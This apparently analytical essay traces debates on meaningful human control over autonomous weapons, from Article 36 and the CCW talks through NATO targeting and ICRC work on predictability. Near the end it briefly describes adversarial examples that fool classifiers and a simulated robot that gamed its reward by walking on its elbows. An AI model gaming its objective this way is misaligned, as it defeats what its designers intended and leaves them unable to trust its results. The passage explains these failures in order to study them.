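In April 2013 Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty rule on the legal review of weapons, published *Killer Robots*, a short paper on the British government's policy. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step. The note added that this would be lawful if the system could properly assess the principles of the law of war.

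Article 36 wanted to know what the minister's promise ruled out. Someone who programs a weapon controls it in a sense, and so does a general who runs the campaign that uses it. The group therefore asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that would involve.

"Meaningful" was meant to rule out control in name only, such as that of an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes. "Human" ruled out the doctrine note's idea that software might do the legal assessment by itself. "Control" required more than a person's presence or formal responsibility, because someone who watches a strike but cannot influence it does not control it.

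The last two words, "individual attacks", came from the structure of the law. Additional Protocol I places the duties of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a commander assesses proportionality for that attack. If general authority over a mission were enough, a commander could make one assessment and let a weapon strike for a week. Heather Roff, an American scholar of the ethics of war, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed this concern in 2016, arguing that each time people stretch the word "attack" to cover more machine activity, they weaken human legal judgement, even though the rules remain in force.

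A battery that fires forty shells at one enemy position may be carrying out a single attack, so the group's formula did not require a new human decision for every projectile. The formula left open how far one attack can extend in space and time, and this later became one of the hardest questions in the dispute.

Article 36 said that other adjectives, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", might serve instead of "meaningful". In 2016 it explained that it preferred "meaningful" because the word suggested a general principle and something more than an administrative procedure, while "appropriate" seemed to depend too much on context and "effective" too much on results.

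### From Heyns's report to the Geneva talks

In the same month, April 2013, Heyns submitted to the UN Human Rights Council his own report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He defined them much as the Pentagon had defined autonomous weapons. He asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using them until governments had agreed on an international framework.

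In the report, Heyns accepted that a robot would not kill from panic or revenge, and that it might hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot to save himself. But he warned that the rules of distinction and proportionality would be difficult to program, that nobody might answer for an unlawful killing, and that governments would go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. His deepest objection, which applied however well the machines performed, was that a machine has neither morality nor mortality, and that a decision to kill should come from a person who can grasp what it means to take a life.

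Heyns was also sceptical of the veto. He wrote that a supervisor may be unable to use it when the machine decides in a fraction of a second on information the supervisor cannot see. In that case the human is out of the loop in practice. The Patriot shootings of 2003 had already come close to this. The moratorium never came about, but the report put the campaigners' concern on the UN's agenda.

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in Geneva in May 2014. A French ambassador chaired the meeting. Article 36 circulated papers to the delegates, and many of them adopted its phrase "meaningful human control". According to the chair's report, several delegations thought the concept was a useful way to approach autonomy, while others wanted to study it further first, a division that has lasted.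 Two more informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016, before the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts.

The phrase probably spread partly because endorsing it committed nobody to much. States that wanted a ban could endorse it, and so could states that believed their existing weapons already complied.

### What the first definitions required

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 US directive. Horowitz, one of the two researchers who conducted the later survey on automation bias, went on to run the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive.

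The 2015 paper "Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" proposed three components. The first requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. The second requires them to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The third requires that the weapon be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it in practice.

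Horowitz and Scharre also distinguished two views that the phrase had obscured. On one view, meaningful human control is a principle of design and use that helps armed forces obey existing law, so a weapon that people can use lawfully has to meet no further requirement. On the other, it is an additional requirement, because the law was written for human fighters and never had to forbid them to hand the decision to a machine. Governments that accept the same three components can therefore still disagree about whether to write a treaty.

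Roff and Moyes offered a longer account in April 2016, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the third Geneva meeting. They began from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button at a computer's prompting, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. From these they derived four elements:

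- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The elements depend on one another. Information about a weapon is little use if the weapon behaves erratically, and it is unfair to hold someone accountable for a result they could not have foreseen. Both accounts also extend well beyond the moment of firing to include designers, testers and trainers, but neither explains how decisions at those stages add up to control, which several writers tried to do after 2016. Of the four elements, predictability has remained influential the longest, because the ICRC based on it one of the two prohibitions it has sought since 2021.

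### A button and a distant ship

In a hypothetical case, a person alone in a closed room presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon at a target that a computer has chosen. This arrangement has a human "in the loop", which counts as the strictest category of control, because the weapon doesn't fire until the person acts, and the person could refuse.

Neither definition is met, because the person presses the button consciously but knows nothing about the target or surroundings that would bear on whether the strike is lawful. Even if the computer were perfectly reliable, the person would contribute nothing to the decision. The arrangement fails the second element on Roff and Moyes's list and meets the third only in that the person makes a physical movement. It also distorts accountability, since an inquiry would trace the strike to the person who pressed the button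 and might look no further.

If the light were replaced with a screen showing the symbol for an incoming missile, the person in the room would be close to the position of the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. The crew knew more than that person but had little evidence from outside the system that classified the aircraft. Neither definition specifies how much independent information is enough. The crew lacked meaningful control on a strict reading, but on a lenient one they had as much as anyone could expect under missile attack.

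In the second case, by contrast, a naval commander learns from a patrol aircraft that an enemy warship is 100 kilometres away, far beyond the horizon, and launches a homing missile at it. The missile cannot receive messages, so after launch he cannot steer it or call it back. He cannot see the target either, and the missile's own radar finds the ship at the end of the flight.

The commander does much better than the person with the button. He has chosen a particular ship, knows what the missile's seeker responds to, and has a recent report of other vessels nearby. At 300 metres a second, the flight lasts about five and a half minutes, in which a ship doing 30 knots can move about 5 kilometres. The seeker therefore has to search a circle of about 80 square kilometres, and the commander can judge beforehand whether a ferry is likely to enter it.

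All three of Horowitz and Scharre's components can be present here. Roff and Moyes's third element is harder to satisfy, because nobody can intervene after the missile is launched. If "the potential to intervene" means a working abort command during flight, the missile fails, as do artillery shells and unguided bombs. It passes if a decision a few minutes before impact is timely enough. The second reading fits the purpose of the element better, since so little can change in a few minutes, but how well it fits depends on the flight time. A slow weapon that took an hour to arrive would have to search a circle of nearly 10,000 square kilometres for the same ship, and a report from before the launch would be a poor guide to the traffic there.

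The commander's position also changes if he sends the missile into a shipping lane to hit any warship it finds. He is no more constrained than before, and the hardware may be identical, but he no longer knows which ship he is attacking. The way he uses the weapon has made it autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the reverse situation, in which forces field weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous ones, and only doctrine and policy keep them that way.

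### Is the phrase too vague, or too strict?

The most common complaint about meaningful human control is that nobody knows what it means. A rule that each state can interpret for itself may restrain no one, and it can make weapons seem acceptable because a person is involved somewhere in the process. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof saw some use in the vagueness, because it allows states to agree on a principle before they can agree on its details. But she argued that existing humanitarian law sets a minimum. Under this minimum, a state may not interpret the phrase in a way that would weaken the protections civilians already have, for instance by treating an indiscriminate attack as lawful because a person approved it.

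Lawyers routinely work with vague standards, and the ban on "excessive" civilian harm is hardly more exact than "meaningful human control". Crootof's floor prevents the worst abuse of the phrase but doesn't settle whether the phrase requires anything more. If meaningful human control requires only what the law of war already requires, then the first of Horowitz and Scharre's two views is right and the phrase is mainly a guide to compliance. Those who want it to forbid more have to specify what else it forbids.

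Other critics think the phrase demands too much. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed that a commander should have full awareness of the target area, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. A navy could hardly use the Phalanx under these rules, and the missile fired at the distant ship would be unlawful too. States will not sign a treaty that outlaws weapons they have relied on for decades, especially when those weapons are more accurate than earlier ones.

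The best reply is that this objection applies to one demanding definition. Roff and Moyes's elements allow for a commander who knows the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A gun that fires only at fast objects close to a warship can meet most of them because its task is narrow. Article 36 had also invited states to explain how they keep control over the weapons they already own, so that the standard could draw on practice.

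If meaningful control is defined as whatever armed forces do, the standard will fall as they automate more, which Bode and Watts believe has already happened in air defence. Long acceptance also does not prove that a weapon is acceptable. Most armies had anti-personnel mines until a majority of states renounced them in 1997. It seems reasonable to treat an established weapon as evidence of what control can look like, and then to ask whether the conditions that made it tolerable, such as an empty sea, still hold where a new weapon would be used.

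### "Control" or "judgment"

The United States has never adopted the British group's phrase. Its main argument is that "control" describes the wrong thing, since people often can't control a munition after launch and nobody faults them for it. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment, as the directive uses the term, requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. By this definition, the naval commander fully exercised his judgment when he decided to launch.

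In a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the United States also argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgement, because he approved its recommendations by reflex. But more automation may help a weapon do what its commander intends, as when a seeker steers a missile to the ship he chose rather than the one beside it.

Article 36 had used the same example of an operator acting by reflex to explain why control must be "meaningful". Both sides reject that operator and both can approve of the commander, so the choice between "control" and "judgement" matters less than the dispute suggests. In a memorandum of April 2016, Human Rights Watch defended "control" as the stronger word because it covers both judgement and the power to act on it. This seems right, if incomplete. A commander's judgement protects nobody if the weapon then does something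 he did not expect, and the directive itself requires forms of control, namely testing, time limits and a way to deactivate functions. The American objection holds only if "control" is taken narrowly to mean steering the weapon.

The choice of adjective matters more than the choice of noun. "Appropriate" lets the level of human involvement vary with the weapon and the setting, which is sensible, but under the directive the state that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere and that outsiders can invoke. In the drafts from 2024 to 2026, negotiators used both nouns and kept the American adjective, writing "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

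## Control through design and the targeting process, 2016 to 2020

The first definitions of meaningful human control did not explain how people could control a strike through decisions made years earlier. By 2020, philosophers at Delft University of Technology had derived one explanation from the theory of moral responsibility, and researchers who had studied how NATO chooses its targets had offered another. In both accounts, people can exercise most of their control before they activate a weapon, and the operator's last action matters less than many diplomats had assumed.

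### From free will to weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with the older question of when a person is responsible for an action. They took their answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 described a capacity they called guidance control. People have guidance control over an action if the mental process that leads to it meets two requirements. The process must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances a strong reason to act differently would lead them to do so. It must also be their own, meaning that they see how their choices affect the world and accept that others may blame them for the effects.

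A man whose fear of open spaces keeps him indoors while someone in the street needs help does not respond to reasons in this sense, because he knows he ought to go out but does not act on that knowledge. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because he chose to rely on a process he knew to be random.

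Fischer and Ravizza's theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. If responsibility required a uniquely human power to choose free of those causes, handing any decision to a machine might remove that responsibility. Because the theory requires no such power, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could treat a weapon, its software and its operators as one extended process through which people act. They restated the theory's requirements for that process as two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they called tracking and tracing.

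### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick, who argued in 1981 that knowledge takes more than a true and justified belief. The belief must also follow the facts, so that it would have been different if they had been. For a system that checks whether children are at a target, this gives two tests:

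- if children were present, the system would report them;
- if no children were present, the system would not report any.

Both tests concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a system can fail them despite a perfect record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

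A weapon's behaviour must also match what people have reason to do, given the facts. If the figures at the target are young men carrying explosives, the reason for holding fire may no longer apply, and the system must then behave differently. The system need not be infallible. People may set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose at hand, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how high it should be.

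The reasons must be human, but they may be those of designers, commanders or legislators rather than the operator's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore hold that a weapon is under meaningful human control even when a commander knows it cannot comply with the law of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack, because it does what she wants and she is plainly culpable. Control in their sense is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it.

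This is hard to reconcile with a condition about moral reasons, since it comes close to implying that an obedient weapon passes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for a stricter reading, on which the reasons must be normative ones, which really count for or against an action, and not merely whatever moves the person in charge. On that reading, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, although she is still to blame. The stricter reading is more useful for anybody who wants meaningful human control to protect civilians.

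The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver who could not control his car when it crashed is still responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Someone who relies on an automated system likewise has a duty to check beforehand whether it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

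Tracing fails if no one person has both kinds of understanding. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. The Patriot came close to this in 2003, because its testers knew about its misclassifications but the crews who had to answer for firing it did not.

### A loitering munition with and without an operator

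A radar-hunting munition like the Harpy could be built in two versions. In the first, an operator approves each strike from a screen. The weapon's library of hostile signals is broad enough to match a civilian transmitter beside a clinic. When the weapon finds a match, the operator sees only a symbol for an enemy radar. The engineers know that some civilian signals overlap with military ones but expect the operator to check, while the operator assumes the software has already checked.

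This version fails the tracking condition because if the transmitter were civilian, the same symbol would appear and the operator would approve the same strike. It also fails the tracing condition because no one both understands the overlap and feels answerable for it. Adding a second operator with the same screen would not help.

The second version has no data link, so nobody can intervene after launch. Its library contains only the signal of a single naval radar that no civilian vessel carries. After a patrol aircraft has surveyed a stretch of open sea, a commander who has trained with the weapon and knows its test results sends it there for twenty minutes. If a fishing boat with an ordinary navigation radar entered the area, the weapon would ignore it. The commander knows this and accepts responsibility for what the weapon hits, so the system passes the tracing condition, and there is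 a good case that it passes the tracking condition too.

The claim has a weakness. If the enemy ship surrendered in those twenty minutes with its radar still on, there would be a strong reason to hold fire, and the weapon would not respond to it. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how many unlikely situations the system has to handle correctly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require responsiveness on "a sufficient number of occasions", which leaves whoever sets the standard to decide how many are enough. They allow people to meet the condition by simplifying the surroundings instead of improving the machine. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road closed to cyclists, and a weapon may be under control in an empty sea for the same reason.

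Their assessment of the weapons of 2018 was mostly negative. A robot that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. Better technology and institutions might bring a future weapon under such control, but only in the right kind of operation.

### From conditions to engineering requirements

An engineer cannot build to a specification that says "respond to moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to close this gap in *Meaningful human control* (2021) with four properties that a design team could work towards:

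- an explicit statement of the morally significant situations in which the system may operate;
- compatible pictures of the task and surroundings on the human and the machine side;
- responsibility for each person that matches his or her ability and authority to control the system;
- explicit links between what the system does and the actions of people who know they are responsible.

The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado lacked at least the third, since its crew had the authority to fire but little ability to tell whether they should.

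Much of the practical work since then has concerned cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, uses a scheme that sorts a driver's reasons into levels, from moral ones such as obeying traffic rules, through strategic ones such as getting home, to tactical and operational ones such as overtaking and steering. The car tracks a driver's wish to change lanes smoothly if the driver would consider the manoeuvre smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of control with measurements of their behaviour to find out which measurements are associated with feeling in control.

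These methods would transfer poorly to weapons. A driver immediately notices a rough lane change, but a crew that fires a munition beyond the horizon may never learn what it hit. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that people can feel in control when they are not. Behavioural measures help with this only where researchers can observe many ordinary uses, and armed forces have few of those outside exercises.

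Newer theoretical work has made the tracking condition more exact and also harder to meet. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from distal ones, which are broader and further from the action. A system can follow proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to follow distal ones. For example, a munition might strike exactly the radar its crew described, an hour after headquarters had called off the air raid that made the radar worth destroying. Reasons can also leave more than one action open, the problem named in the title of *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. If two radars are equally good targets, the commander's reasons do not settle which one the weapon should attack first. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), which restates both conditions for AI in general, still describes the division of responsibility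 between operators and designers as debated. The conditions can help diagnose what went wrong with a system, but nobody has yet turned them into a test that a weapons inspector could apply.

### The six phases of a NATO strike

The other account starts from what armed forces already do. The Dutch researcher Merel Ekelhof studied NATO's targeting doctrine, took part in courses and exercises, and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes targeting as a long process of decisions in which the release of a weapon comes near the end.

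Before the targeting process starts, the North Atlantic Council, on which all NATO members sit, decides to intervene, sets broad aims and approves target sets. These are general categories such as air defences or military supplies. A joint force commander then takes over. The six phases of the process overlap, and staff often return to earlier ones.

| Phase | What people decide |
|---|---|
| 1. Commander's aims | What the operation must achieve, and under which limits, for example on civilian harm |
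| 2. Target development | Which particular objects to attack, whether the intelligence on them is correct, whether an attack would be lawful, and which come first |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon to use and how many, how much civilian harm to expect, and which precautions to take |
| 4. Decision and assignment | Whether the commander gives final approval, and which unit receives the task |
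| 5. Planning and execution | The time and direction of the attack, and whether to go ahead or cancel |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the strike had the intended effect and was lawful, and whether to attack again |

The second phase takes more time and staff than most. Analysts study a whole enemy system to find the points where an attack would achieve the commander's aims, which can take many months. A bomb on the wrong part of an oil refinery, for example, could start a fire that endangers the population and ruins a plant the attackers may later have to pay for. Other staff then recheck the intelligence, lawyers review the target, and a board of advisers and national representatives discusses it with the commander, who can approve, reject or suspend it. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

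Most of the people in the targeting process choose targets without firing a weapon, and often before anyone has picked one. Ekelhof concludes that participants in the Geneva debate look for target selection in the wrong place when they focus on the "critical functions" of the weapon itself.

### What the pilot knows

Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) illustrates the point with an ordinary air strike. The post appeared on an ICRC blog but gives her own view, not the organisation's. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. His briefing describes the compound and gives its coordinates and an estimate of civilian harm. When he reaches the area, a computer suggests the best moment to release the bomb, and he presses a switch. The bomb uses satellite signals to steer itself to the coordinates.

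The pilot probably never sees the target. He does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful, because others did both before take-off. When a target emerges at short notice, he may not even know what kind of target it is. His position is uncomfortably close to that of the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

The pilot arguably has meaningful control, since he knowingly releases a particular weapon on a target with a known description. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) thinks the debate should focus on whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions, rather than on the pilot. She calls this arrangement distributed control, and concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Her example at least shows that a strict definition,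 under which the operator must personally assess each target, would already make routine air strikes by human pilots unacceptable.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, had already applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. He focused on the last decision in the process, after which people can no longer influence the violence that follows. That point comes when a sniper pulls the trigger, when a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight can no longer feasibly be reprogrammed, or when a machine that hunts for tanks is launched. Whoever makes this decision must be satisfied that the expected effects will be lawful, given the situation, the way the weapon works, what may change before it strikes, the quality of the intelligence, and the rules. In Roorda's view this is human control, and a weapon used through such a process is never truly autonomous.

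Several governments favoured this approach. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned Ekelhof's research, and the Netherlands argued in Geneva that people exercise control in the "wider loop" of targeting. Britain submitted a paper in 2018 on human involvement throughout a weapon's life cycle, from policy and design through testing to use, and Australia described its own "system of control" in 2019. That year the parties to the CCW endorsed a guiding principle that human-machine interaction may take place at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. In a commentary for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff, who had helped write the 2016 definition, defended a similarly wide view of human control as the whole set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war.

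CNA (2018), an American research organisation, drew on its analyses of recent operations and found that control over the final engagement decision alone would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended a safety net of good practice in targeting, policy and testing. This fits the air-defence accidents, in which the person at the console had to work with earlier mistakes in software, training and planning.

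The F-16 comparison has a weakness, however. The pilot did not assess the compound, but other people had assessed that specific compound. When a crew launches a Harpy, nobody in the organisation has assessed the particular radar it will strike. Roorda's own account of the doctrine distinguishes specific targets that staff have fully developed, such as a certain enemy vehicle at a certain place, from targets that merely belong to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of some type. When forces detect a target of the second kind, they must collect more information and get approval from someone with the authority to give it before they attack. An autonomous weapon that finds such a vehicle and strikes it at once skips this step. NATO's process therefore supports distributing control among people, but it doesn't show that assessing a category of targets can replace assessing the individual target.

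Distributed control also depends on people continuing to do the work of the early phases. Ekelhof warned in 2018 that software that decides what data analysts see, or labels an object as a weapon, could influence the choice of targets as much as automation in the weapon itself. By 2026, the United States was using its Maven Smart System to host, manage and automate targeting workflows, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a report by the British defence institute RUSI. A government that cites its human targeting staff in response to concerns about autonomous weapons will have a weaker argument as software takes over their tasks.

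### Can a machine respond to moral reasons?

Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that no existing robot can do what the tracking condition seems to demand. Such a robot would have to recognise civilians, distinguish them from people in civilian clothes who have joined the fighting, and judge how much harm a strike would justify. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree about present systems.

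Roorda replies that attacks must comply with the law, whether through the weapon's abilities or the way people use it, but that the law does not require a machine to make these judgements. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) similarly argues that the principle governs how commanders use weapons and when they must take greater care, and so cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons.

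This answers the critics for a weapon used over an empty sea. The fewer civilians and ambiguous objects there are, the less moral judgement the situation calls for, and a simple machine may be good enough. The answer is much weaker for a weapon used in a city, where the commander would need to know in advance that no situation requiring such judgement will arise. The argument about distinction is also limited, because the law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, however careful the commander. The objection to blanket bans does not apply to prohibiting that narrower class.

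### Facts that nobody can foresee

Designers write a target profile years before a battle, and planners may approve a target days before a strike. Ekelhof herself gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, local people start to move back in, and acting on the earlier approval would be disastrous. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use, and that armed forces may have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed.

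Roorda accepts that uncertainty is the problem and treats it as something to manage through planning. A commander can name more specific targets, choose target types that don't resemble nearby civilian objects, shrink the area, shorten the time between the decision and the strike, gather more intelligence, keep civilians out with a perimeter, or pick another weapon. If he still isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful, he must postpone or cancel the attack. Roorda notes the paradox that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the less its commander may understand how it will respond, and the more tightly he may want to restrict it.

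The reply is sound up to a point, but it also partly supports the objection, because almost every measure on the list works by bringing human judgement closer to the strike or making the strike easier to foresee. An unmodified weapon on a long mission over a changing area gets neither benefit, however good the process that launched it. The process account therefore justifies some uses of autonomous weapons and rules out others, and it depends on commanders actually refusing the uses it rules out.

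Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that official procedures are enough to produce such commanders, because requiring a general to weigh many factors does not make him able to do it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including the weapon's accuracy and power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

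### The responsibility gap

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Veluwenkamp defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007.

Suppose an autonomous weapon with learned targeting rules destroys a column of refugees. Its programmers did not intend this and could not have predicted it. The commander sent the weapon on a lawful mission and had no reason to expect such a result. The operator could not intervene after activation. The machine cannot deserve blame or feel punishment. If people are responsible only for what they control, and none of these people had control, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because those who fight a just war must be able to identify someone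 who is responsible for the killing.

The argument is weakest when applied to the commander. If he knew that nobody could foresee what the weapon would do, he accepted that risk when he launched it and is responsible for what followed, just as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. A responsibility gap does arise if he reasonably but wrongly believed that he understood the weapon.

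A government could formally close the gap by making someone liable regardless of fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that such strict liability requires only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting a commander who lacked these would be unfair, and courts might refuse. Roorda adds that people also escape punishment for wrongdoing in war with ordinary weapons, and he regards this as a problem for criminal law. He is right that the gap is not new, but a weapon that makes honest ignorance more common would widen it.

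Distributed control makes the difficulty worse, since each person may have done their part properly. In May 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb of the kind in Ekelhof's example, killing three journalists and injuring more than twenty people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav target. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* uses the case to argue that people should concentrate on certifying autonomous weapons instead of controlling them. But certifying the bomb would not have helped in Belgrade, because it went where people had sent it. The failure was in the targeting process, on which Ekelhof and Roorda rely.

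Supporters of distributed control can answer that dividing the work need not divide the responsibility. The tracing condition allows hundreds of people to contribute if at least one of them understands the weapon and knows that he will answer for it. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes settling this through "advance control directives" that people draw up before they deploy an autonomous system. Such a directive would prevent officers from discovering only at the inquiry that each had relied on another. But it cannot supply the understanding, and a commander who signed for a weapon he did not understand would accept the blame without having control. If nobody can predict a weapon's effects, nobody in the chain can meet the tracing condition, however carefully lawyers assign responsibility.

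## What predictability is and which limits increase it, 2018 to 2020

People who control a weapon by designing it and planning its use act hours or years before the strike, so they have to foresee what it will do. Between 2018 and 2020 the ICRC studied what makes an autonomous weapon's effects foreseeable. It published one report on ethics and one on technology, each after a meeting with outside experts, and then worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on practical limits. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a study of the same problem in September 2020.

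### Predictable, reliable, accurate, understandable

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) holds that AI should do what people expect (predictability) and for intelligible reasons (understandability). UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines*, noted that there was little clarity about the right level of either, or about how to measure and enforce it. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, treats predictability, understandability, reliability and explainability as separate dimensions of transparency. Accuracy is distinct from all four, and a system can have any one of these five properties while lacking another.

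| Property | What it measures | A system that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | How consistently the system works as intended | A mine that always explodes under a certain weight is reliable but unpredictable, because nobody knows who will step on it |
| Accuracy | How often its classifications are right on a given set of cases | An image classifier that scores 99 per cent in a test is accurate on that test, but it may give no reason for any answer |
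| Predictability | How well people can foresee what it will do, and with what effects | Old shells are predictable but unreliable if their users know that one in ten will fail to explode |
| Understandability | How well people can grasp why it does what it does | The rule "treat anything fast and descending as a missile" is easy to understand but inaccurate when allied jets are landing |
| Explainability | Whether people can obtain reasons for a particular output | A program that lists ten thousand weighted factors for each decision is explainable, but no operator could understand it |

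The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) further divides predictability into a narrow and a broad sense. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if people know the process by which it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if they also know the outcome of activating it in particular circumstances. A radar-hunting munition like the Harpy may find the right signal every time and never attack anything else, which makes it reliable and predictable in the narrow sense. The ICRC still calls it highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because its user cannot foresee the particular strike. In this sense, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree.

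The broad sense is useful but rather coarse, because what the user doesn't know matters only if it would affect the decision to attack. If five identical enemy radars stand in an empty desert, not knowing which one the munition will destroy harms no civilian and probably doesn't change the legal assessment. If one of the five stands beside a clinic, the same ignorance could be fatal.

It also matters whether a user who can't predict the outcome knows the odds. A gambler can't foresee the next throw of a die, but he knows the chance of a six and can decide whether a bet is reasonable. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that people need to know both the probability of an event and its consequences to assess a risk, and that they may have no way to estimate the probability if a weapon is inherently unpredictable.

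The ICRC concedes that nothing is completely predictable, including weapons that people aim themselves. Shells can miss, and civilians can walk into places that were empty a minute earlier. An autonomous weapon adds its own uncertainty to the risks of an ordinary attack.

### Five sources of unpredictability

Even the simplest autonomous weapon may work predictably in one place but not in another, or in the same place on a different day. According to the ICRC, airspace and the deep sea are generally less complex than places on land, which is one reason engineers can vouch for an aircraft's autopilot more easily than for a self-driving car. How long a weapon operates matters as much as where. The ICRC's ethics report contrasts a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering, during which the traffic, the weather and the front line may all change. Mines are the extreme case, because a mine without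 a self-destruct mechanism stays active indefinitely and has no off switch.

An enemy can deliberately add to the uncertainty. Researchers have shown that small stickers on a stop sign can make an image-recognition system classify it as a speed limit sign. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle, and a baseball that it labelled as an espresso. These tricks are harder than they look because the pattern has to work from different angles and distances, and a pattern that fools one algorithm may not fool another. Most people on a city street are not trying to confuse self-driving cars, but the ICRC points out that a weapon's user could assume the enemy would constantly be trying to confuse the weapon. An enemy could also deceive a munition that follows simple rules instead of using machine learning, for example by drawing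 it in with a transmitter that copies a radar's signal.

Machine learning adds the problem of unfamiliar data. A machine-learning model derives its own patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nobody can be sure which patterns it has derived. In the ICRC's example, a classifier trained on pictures of cats sitting on chairs might recognise cats only when they are on chairs, or label an empty chair as a cat. Developers also face a trade-off. A model that is too simple misses important patterns, but one that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones, and correcting one fault can worsen the other. The accuracy developers measure in tests applies in the field only if the test examples resemble what the weapon will encounter there.

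Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a goal, can produce stranger results. Developers once rewarded a simulated six-legged robot for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. The program met this goal in a way none of them had foreseen, by flipping the robot over and moving it on its elbows so that its feet never touched the ground.

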